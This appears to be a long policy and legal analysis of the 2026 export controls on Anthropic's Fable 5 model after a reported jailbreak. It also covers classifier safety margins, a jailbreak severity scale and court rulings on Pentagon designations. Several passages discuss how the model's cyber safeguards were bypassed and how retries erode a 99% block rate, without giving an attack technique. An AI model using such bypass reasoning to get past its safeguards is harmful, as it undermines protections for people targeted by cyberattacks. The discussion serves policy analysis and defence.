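Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises Politico's reporting. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". This explains why officials lost patience, but it isn't evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because a company that believes a flaw is minor might ask for more time whether or not it is right.

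Anthropic's own launch documents gave officials better grounds for worry. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed a jailbreak by the AISI. The institute's testers developed it for single exchanges within hours, and within days they extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's statement on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak can still be true, because Hayum doesn't describe the institute's jailbreak as universal. But an official who had read about it would have had reason to doubt that only trivial bypasses were possible.

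In its statement that Friday, Anthropic mentioned only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The omission matters because officials feared exploits more than bug reports. The omission might be innocent, since the company was writing within hours of the order, but a regulator would be right to remember it.

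### The results of 30 June

When the controls ended, Anthropic published the results of giving weaker models the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, all identified the flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

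Anthropic explains this by how it set the classifier. The classifier can't perfectly separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so Anthropic has it also block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than ever before. Similarly, a park might put a fence 50 metres back from a cliff, so that someone who climbs it is still far from the edge. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which falls within the margin.

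Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report at the time, agreed. She runs Luta Security, sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and had received the report from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the model was doing what defenders need it to do every day. Anthropic had chosen her but wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic report quoted by Willison. Some in the administration reportedly dismissed her as a "radical Democrat" (Kahn 2026). Her politics would matter if we had to rely on her opinion, but another expert with the report could check her main claim.

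Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. She was about half right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, the drawback she had warned about.

A block rate of 99% is less reassuring than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says that in the few cases where information does get through, it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and a hundred near-identical attempts would be fairly easy to spot.

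According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick signed the order. But the account comes from the company they were testing, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be very strong and still have a specific gap.

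Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, that it still knew of no critical jailbreak of Fable 5. It also decided to let every user of the new model search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had often refused to do. It continued to block the same search in compiled programs, where such searches help attackers more. Allowing source code searches fits Anthropic's claim that much of what Fable refused in June was harmless, but this is weak support because Anthropic made both the claim and the decision.

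### The security specialists' letter

Within days of the order, nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, and it had almost 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that specialists used several other models for the same work, and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. IAPP also quotes their request for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks.

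The signatories know a great deal about defending networks, so their letter is good evidence that the order hurt defenders. It is much weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. Their claim of "not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own results. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and 88.4% against 8.8% is a large gap. The claim would have been easier to defend if the signatories had limited it to what Fable did in Amazon's tests.

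### Danger compared with what?

Officials and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Officials asked whether someone could get hacking help from Fable that its safeguards should have stopped, and the answer was yes. Anthropic asked whether that help was any better than what a hacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic's question is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing Fable protects nobody from an attack that Opus 4.8 or Kimi would have helped with anyway.

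The Firefox results can show how much this matters. Suppose a hacker makes 100 attempts to build an exploit and succeeds at the rates found in Anthropic's test. Those rates probably overstate the hacker's chances, because the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

| What the hacker uses | Working exploits | Added by Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, already on sale | 9 | – |
| Fable, with a bypass that exposes nothing beyond Opus 4.8's ability | 9 | 0 |
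| Fable, with a bypass that exposes a tenth of the difference | 17 | 8 |
| The underlying model with no safeguards | 88 | 79 |

The hacker would have had the nine working exploits in the second row even without Fable. An official who looked only at what the bypassed Fable could do would miss this and be alarmed. But a bypass that exposed just a tenth of the difference would nearly double the hacker's success, so a narrow jailbreak is not necessarily safe. To show that this one was, Anthropic needs its stronger claim that the jailbreak exposed none of the difference.

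The comparison also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, when nothing else could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If each leak is measured against what existing models already offer, every developer can truthfully say that its own leak adds little, even as each new model raises the baseline and hackers get better help. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were Anthropic's, so the company had done much to set the baseline it was judging itself against. This is a good reason for legislators to worry about the total danger from all models and to set rules for every developer, but a weak reason to withdraw one model and leave the other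 seven or eight on sale.

### Mowshowitz's test

Anthropic's tests have a more serious gap. They showed that weaker models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report, but not that the bypassed Fable could do no more than that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doesn't share the worry that it could do more, but he illustrates it with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The concern is that the bear is loose, however little damage it has done so far.

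In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to find out whether it was:

1. Take real software with a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, which Mythos found and exploited and which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Ask testers to attack the software using Fable and Amazon's technique, without telling them where the flaw is or what it is.
3. Ask other testers to try the same thing with Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5.
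4. Compare the results.

If the testers with Fable do clearly better, the bypass exposed something that matters, but if all the testers fail equally often, it probably didn't. The design is good because it tests the very ability that made Mythos frightening, whereas Amazon's researchers knew in advance which flaws were in much of their test code. The test would need to cover more than one piece of software, since a single failure might be bad luck, and it would have to be run in private, since the flaws are real.

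Anthropic could have run the test, since it had Amazon's report, the model with and without safeguards, and a collection of flaws Mythos had found. The NSA probably could have too, since it was reportedly using Mythos. Anthropic was better placed to find out what the bypass exposed, and only Anthropic could fix it. Officials were better placed to know which hostile groups were looking for such a tool and what they might do with it that month. Those facts affect how much harm a serious jailbreak would do, but they can't make a minor one serious.

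Neither side could have finished the experiment in an afternoon, so someone had to decide on 12 June without its results. Mowshowitz thinks there was no jailbreak and that the government's claim was nonsense. He still accepts that the White House should get "some deference" when it asserts an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued its case, if only because refusing was bad politics. He thinks deference should end once people can examine the actual claims, which a test like his could have allowed within a week or two.

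### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" covers everything from a harmless answer that a filter should have blocked to a method that unlocks a model's full hacking ability. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version that Anthropic published in July gives a jailbreak points on four measures:

1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
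2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy it is to find and use. Assessors can raise the level, for instance when a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

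On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass scores zero on the first measure and is a CJS-0. If it opened up dangerous portions of Mythos, as officials believed, it would score high on that measure, and if it also worked for many kinds of attack, it could well be critical. The scale therefore narrows the argument to something people can test, though it doesn't settle who was right. Two officials who disagreed about whether the jailbreak was "serious" could at least agree that they needed to know the capability gain.

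The rule about zero gives great power to whoever decides that a jailbreak adds nothing, and a developer with a product on sale will be tempted to decide that often. Hayum's scale at CNAS is similar, with measures for how widely a jailbreak works, how long a task it survives, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how far the technique could spread. But he would have CAISI and the NSA assess each jailbreak by reproducing the attack, trying variations of it, and testing it on models from across the industry. This is better than letting the developer assess jailbreaks of its own model. Trying variations would also help to close the gap in Anthropic's tests, because a small change to a harmless bypass might produce a harmful one.

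### Is a warning about the model evidence about the fault?

David Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly play down a hole in Fable's safeguards after warning how dangerous the model behind them was. But that warning is evidence of how much harm a complete bypass might do, and almost no evidence about whether Amazon had found one.

The warning still affects what officials should do, because a sensible decision depends on both how likely the bypass is to be complete and how much damage it could do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking Fable down for a weekend would cost everyone $50 million, and leaving a complete bypass open for the same weekend would do $5 billion of damage. Taking it down is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is complete is greater than 1%. If Anthropic had described a much weaker model that could do only $100 million of damage, the chance would have to be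 above 50%. So the company's warnings reduced the amount of evidence officials needed before acting, without giving them any more evidence that the bypass was complete.

They also can't replace evidence that arrives later. Once Anthropic and Moussouris had examined the report, a complete bypass looked much less likely, though the model itself was no less dangerous. If the chance of a bypass fell to one in a thousand, the expected damage in this example would be $5 million, a tenth of the cost of keeping the model down.

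Anthropic also warned that jailbreaks would happen, which is closer to evidence about the fault. But it expects many minor jailbreaks, some narrow harmful ones and perhaps eventually a universal one. If that forecast is right, a newly reported jailbreak is probably minor.

Sacks might reply that he has no reason to believe Anthropic's reassurances. Officials could reasonably rely more on the company's warning than on its reassurances. The British institute ran its own tests on the underlying model and confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking, whereas the finding that weaker models could match Fable's results came mainly from Anthropic, which wanted Fable back on sale. But the Commerce Department employed testers who could have checked that finding too.

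## What the law says about advocacy, discretion and retaliation

Anthropic did not give up any legal right by asking for regulation. American courts sometimes hold people to their earlier statements. The doctrine closest to the charge of inconsistency is judicial estoppel, which stops a party from winning a case by taking one position and then winning another by taking the opposite position.

The leading example is *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In the 1970s the two states had quarrelled over lobster fishing near the mouth of the river between them. They settled by agreeing that an old royal decree, which ran the border up the "Middle of the River", meant the middle of the shipping channel, and the Supreme Court approved the settlement. In 2000 New Hampshire sued again and said that the border ran along Maine's bank, which would have given it the whole harbour and a naval shipyard. The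 Court refused to let it change its story. It looked mainly at three things:

1. Does the party's new position clearly contradict its old one?
2. Did a court accept the old position?
3. Would the party gain an unfair advantage by switching?

Dario Amodei's essay of 10 June fails the second test because he wrote it for the public and legislators, and no court had relied on it. It is also doubtful that the essay meets the first test, since he asked for a blocking power with conditions attached.

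In the Pentagon litigation, Anthropic told a judge that it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it, and it won partly on that point. If the company later told another court the opposite, a judge might well hold it to its first statement.

A company's statements to regulators can also occasionally bind it. Insurers in New Jersey told state regulators that a new pollution clause would hardly change their coverage, then used the clause to refuse claims after the regulators approved it. In 1993 the state's highest court held the insurers to what they had told the regulators, though many other states have declined to follow the ruling. Anthropic would be doing something comparable if it got officials to approve Fable 5 by misdescribing its safeguards. Calling for a law is different because it tells officials what the company wants and doesn't mislead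 them about a product.

Waiver doesn't help Anthropic's critics either. People waive a right by knowingly giving it up, but Amodei's essay asked for protection against arbitrary decisions.

The First Amendment also protects the right to "petition the Government for a redress of grievances", which covers lobbying for a law as well as complaining about one. It covers selfish lobbying too. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for rules that would hurt truckers, even if they aimed to ruin the truckers. So if the critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture are right about its motives, they have a political complaint but probably not a legal one. If a company lost its right to contest orders by asking for a law, every company would have a good reason not to ask.

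### Public statements as evidence

A company's statements can still be used as evidence against it in court. Under the federal rules, a party can't exclude its own past statements as hearsay. Suppose criminals use a jailbroken Fable to rob a bank, and the bank sues Anthropic for negligence. Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody foresaw this, because it had written in June of "very real risks to cybersecurity". The bank would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless about its safeguards and that this carelessness caused the loss.

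Anthropic has long explained in public how it trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and it regards this as one of its main contributions to safety. In the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's description of the "coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology" that the training is meant to produce. The judges used the quotation to establish that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, which was most of what the government had to show, and not to hold the company to a promise.

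Officials' statements can also be evidence of retaliation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on Pete Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" when it found that he had punished the company for speaking.

### The legal basis of the June order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets his department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. Most licence requirements are in published lists, but the regulations also let the department impose them through "is informed" letters like the one Anthropic received. The June letter cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers foreign military intelligence, and section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, a part of the Act on emerging technology. Just Security, writing before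 the letter became public, had supposed that Lutnick relied on the rule for weapons of mass destruction instead.

Both provisions allow private notice, so the form of the letter was probably lawful. Its content is easier to attack.

Section 744.22 is aimed at certain countries, but Lutnick used it against every foreigner. The list of countries would hardly matter if he could justify this on the grounds that anyone might pass on what they got from the model.

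Section 4817 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that several departments have jointly identified through a process that includes public comment. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler claimed that other departments didn't have to review the June decision, and he may be right under the rule on military intelligence. But section 4817 gave the order little support unless the departments had already identified models like Fable 5 through the joint process.

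It is also unclear whether using Fable is an export at all. The "deemed export" rule, which made Anthropic cut off foreigners inside the United States, applies to releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign national. That clearly covers a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who works on the model's code, but it doesn't obviously cover a Canadian customer who types a question and gets an answer, because the model stays on the company's computers. Since 2009, the department's guidance has generally treated providing remote access to a computer as a service, not an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the Act, which suggests many members thought the Act didn't cover it.

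The government could reasonably reply that if Fable writes a working attack for a foreign user, the attack itself may be controlled technology, and Fable has transferred it to that user. This argument is good for some answers but weak for most, such as help with a cover letter. It better supports controlling what Fable gives foreigners on a few subjects than controlling all access.

### Whether a court could have stopped it

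SE Gyges argued that Amodei was already protected against arbitrary decisions because he could take them to a judge. That protection was weak in the case of the June order.

Companies that think an agency has treated them arbitrarily normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export decisions from those provisions, so a judge could not have overturned the order as arbitrary or capricious, even if the judge found Lutnick's reasons very poor.

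Two kinds of claim survive the exemption. One is that officials plainly went beyond the powers Congress gave them. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, argued this after the department put it on a trade blacklist over forced labour, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it. The official's mistake has to be glaring, not just a doubtful reading of the statute. The argument that access is not an export might have met that standard, but I would not advise a company to depend on it.

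A company can also argue that officials violated the Constitution. Anthropic's best claim would have been due process, since it said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. In 2014 the same appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court said Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. But in a real emergency officials can hold the hearing afterwards, and winning a due process claim often gets a company only a better procedure. In August 2026 the court found that the Pentagon had wrongly denied Hesai, a Chinese company, a hearing before labelling it a military company, but left the label in place while officials tried again.

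The regulations also allow an appeal within the department. It goes to the under secretary, so in June Kessler would have had to decide whether to overrule his own boss.

Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. One of its customers did sue, but Lutnick lifted the controls before any judge ruled on whether they were lawful. Judges usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the disputed order. They can let it continue if officials might do the same thing again, and Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls. Even so, courts are poorly suited to reviewing such a short-lived order. The June controls lasted 18 days, and in the Pentagon dispute, even a fast emergency injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued.

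### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon litigation went much further, because Hegseth had used two laws that do allow judges to review his reasons. One is section 3252 of title 10, which Congress passed because it feared that hostile suppliers would slip malicious code into military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers similar ground in broader language and sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

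| | US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb for tampering | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Do open contract limits count? | No | Yes |
| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No |
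| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2-1 |

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage. On that reading, a supplier is not a saboteur if it says openly which uses it won't permit and declines to sign a contract without those limits. The government replied that Anthropic's hostility showed it might become a saboteur, but Lin found nothing to support the inference that a stubborn negotiator would sabotage its software.

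The government's evidence had also weakened. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page memo behind the designation. He mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead poison a future version. But the military tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

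Lin also faulted the procedure. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but he sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

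She also found violations of due process and of the First Amendment. The government conceded that no statute supported the part of Hegseth's post that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling leaves the department free to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

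### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the broader statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive, and the majority wrote that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". It reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the company controls the product in a way that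 may deny the military some uses.

The text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of one item on the list and left it off the others. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's role in it.

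Lin had considered the same incidents and given them little weight. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The incidents prove very little about sabotage, but they show that the department couldn't be completely sure what Claude would do, and that uncertainty was enough under the majority's definition.

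The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it has no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military will need new versions, and Anthropic trains those. Lin's answer was that the military can test a new version and refuse it. This protects against hidden tampering better than against dependence, because a department that has built its systems around Claude and dislikes the next version has a problem even if nobody deceived it.

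The court was more forgiving about procedure too. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the department sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, received a response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. In the majority's view, a company that has already argued its case and lost can't show that arguing it sooner would have helped. This is a bit hard on Anthropic, because people find it easier to listen before they have announced a decision publicly, which is much of the reason for requiring notice first.

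### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. It comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious code, and she read it as covering similar acts of subversion by deception. On her reading, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

Her best argument is that if Anthropic's replacement also wants a limit that the Secretary of War dislikes, it must either drop the limit or risk the same label. The majority's definition is very wide. Every software company decides what its product will do, and nearly every licence forbids something. A firm that sells the army a mapping program and won't let it copy the program onto extra machines is also controlling the product to deny a use.

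The majority could reply that meeting the definition is not enough, because the Secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Those requirements are real limits on paper, but the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without reviewing each contractor's uses of Claude. If a secretary can show that no milder measure is reasonably available just by saying that such measures would be slow and uncertain, he will seldom fail to meet that requirement.

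I find Henderson's reading more persuasive, mostly because a law whose definition begins with "sabotage" is an odd place to put ordinary licensing disputes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Still, the statute does include "any person" and omit "maliciously", and two of the three judges read that wording literally.

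### Did officials punish Anthropic for speaking?

The government can't cancel a contract to punish a contractor for its opinions. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1996 in a case brought by Keen Umbehr, a trash hauler in Kansas who had criticised the county commissioners for years and then lost his contract with the county. A company that sues on these grounds must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that officials did it serious harm, and that they did so because of the speech. Even then, officials can win by proving that they would have done the same regardless of the speech.

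Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government had harmed it. They disagreed about the cause.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, which relies mostly on the order of events. The department gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term. The majority said that insults like Hegseth's "seldom" give a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully, and that even his angriest post was about access to Claude.

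Lin looked at the same weeks and asked why a failed negotiation had ended in a public blacklisting. The limits had been in the contract for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth announced the punishment a day after Amodei publicly refused, while Michael was still trying to close a deal.

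The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic would have kept its contract if it had accepted the term. Hegseth had said so in person on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement. But an event can have two necessary causes. A policeman might ticket a driver who speeds and insults him, but let the driver off for either one alone. The publicity could therefore have mattered as well as the refusal, and the memo explicitly states that it did.

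The courts were also judging different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which covers the department's own supply chain. Lin's case also included the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It is quite possible that, if Anthropic had stayed quiet, the department would still have dropped it from its systems but nobody would have told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop using Claude. The rulings still partly conflict, because Lin also found the formal designation retaliatory, and it came out of the same determination and memo as the exclusion.

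Neither court found that officials had punished Anthropic for wanting AI regulation, and the D.C. Circuit expressly rejected the idea. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the department's position on surveillance and weapons. She did not decide a separate claim based on the right to petition.

### How both rulings can stand

A court can hold that one law doesn't authorise an action that another law does. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny. The two courts do disagree about the First Amendment, but neither has to follow the other. Lin must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

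For now, Anthropic has won most of the legal arguments but no longer has the department as a customer. Lin ruled that the older designation, the order to other agencies and the ban on contractors are unlawful. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

Both results could change. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided in November. Courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels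 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

### What deference does to an objection

Judges defer to officials on national security mainly because officials know more about threats and are accountable for them. The D.C. Circuit said that national security assessments call for "more deference" than usual. Judge Lin also accepted that officials are owed deference, but ruled against them. The two courts differed largely because they disagreed about what the officials had to predict.

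Suppose a town lets its warden ban any dog that is likely to attack people. A judge who knows nothing about dogs will trust the warden's opinion of a growling Alsatian, but she'll want evidence that it growled or did something similar. If the town instead lets him ban any dog that is able to bite, she has nothing to check, because all dogs can bite. Lin read section 3252 as the first kind of rule, and even "maximum deference" couldn't make up for the missing evidence of sabotage. The majority in Washington read the 2018 law as closer to the second kind.

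A company that challenges officials on a security question will do badly in court if it argues that they have exaggerated the risk. It has a better chance if it argues that the statute covers a different risk, that officials skipped a required step, or that they acted for a forbidden reason. Judges think they can answer these questions for themselves.

A company that sues also has to survive until the court rules. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. Its final decision came 200 days after Anthropic sued. Anthropic could afford to wait that long, but a start-up with one big government contract would probably have accepted the department's terms by the second month.

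### Lawful and fair

People who cite these rulings in the argument about who should defer to whom often claim that they decided more than they did. The D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth was allowed to exclude Claude, not that Claude was fit to control weapons or that Anthropic's limits were unreasonable. It said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but treated them as irrelevant. Lin did not decide that Amodei was right about autonomous weapons. Anthropic would have had no case if the department had simply stopped buying Claude because it thought he was wrong.

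An export order like the one in June can be arbitrary and still lawful, because Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual legal test for arbitrary action. An order could also be justified but unlawful. If Fable's safeguards had failed completely, suspending it for a week would have been wise and fair to everyone, even if a court later held that typing a question into a chatbot is not an export.

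Anthropic, too, had every right to contest both actions, whatever its chief executive had written in his essays, but having a right to object doesn't make the objection a good one. Someone can accept all of this law and still think the company should have pulled Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June while it argued its case.

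## Whether written rules would limit officials as well as companies

On a Friday in June, Howard Lutnick forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with a private letter that no court could easily review. Between then and November 2026, the White House, members of Congress and Anthropic all proposed written rules for frontier models. One way to compare the proposals is to ask whether, under each, Anthropic could still have refused to take the model down and Lutnick could still have sent his letter. A rule that limits only the company gives officials one more tool, while one that limits only officials leaves the public relying on the company.

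### The executive order and the promises of 30 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the approach.

The order did not bind companies or officials. A developer could decline a review, and a president can revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump had done with Biden's. Most such orders also say that no one can enforce them in court, so Anthropic could hardly have asked a judge to make Lutnick use the review first. Officials complained that the company had failed to honour the order, although the scheme was voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI describes what followed on 12 June as a "de facto licensing regime".

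When the controls ended, Anthropic made four promises:

1. It would give government testers early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
2. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order had set up.
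3. It would create teams for joint research and give the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing.
4. It would work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard.

A promise made to end a ban can be fair. A factory that agrees to clean up a river because it would otherwise lose in court has no grounds for complaint, but if the case against it were baseless, the same promise would look more like extortion. Whether officials extorted these promises therefore depends largely on whether the controls were justified, which depends on how serious the jailbreak was. Much of what was promised was also not new. Anthropic had been letting government partners test its models for nearly two years, and it had its own reasons to want a shared standard.

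The bigger problem is that the terms are loose and only one side can enforce them. The first promise gives no number of days, and if Anthropic decided that its next model wasn't a material advance, Lutnick could disagree, treat that as a breach and bring back the controls. When the Federal Trade Commission settles with a company, it publishes the proposed order, invites public comment, and has to go to court for penalties if the company breaks the order. That company has also given in under pressure, but it knows what it agreed to and who will judge whether it complied.

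The third promise could also make it awkward for a regulator to fail a company's models, because the regulator would be testing them with computing power the company donated and alongside the company's own staff.

### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it would work like this:

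1. Independent evaluators check a developer's models. They certify their own qualifications and register with the Commerce Department, and the developer may pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must report it to the department within 72 hours.
3. If the department wants to block a model, it petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
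4. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
5. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It must consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

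These are very tight limits on officials. Judges normally defer to officials more on national security than on other matters, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case, and the draft would forbid that extra deference. On 12 June Lutnick had a report from Amazon and a review by the National Security Agency, and only a few hours. Under the draft, he would have had to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent, probably without being able to name an attacker. He would have deserved to lose if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but he might well have lost even if officials were right, at least that weekend.

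Deferring to nobody can also favor the company. Judges who have to settle a technical question on their own will be swayed by whoever explains it best, and a frontier developer can usually send more experts than the department can. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, but they rarely do.

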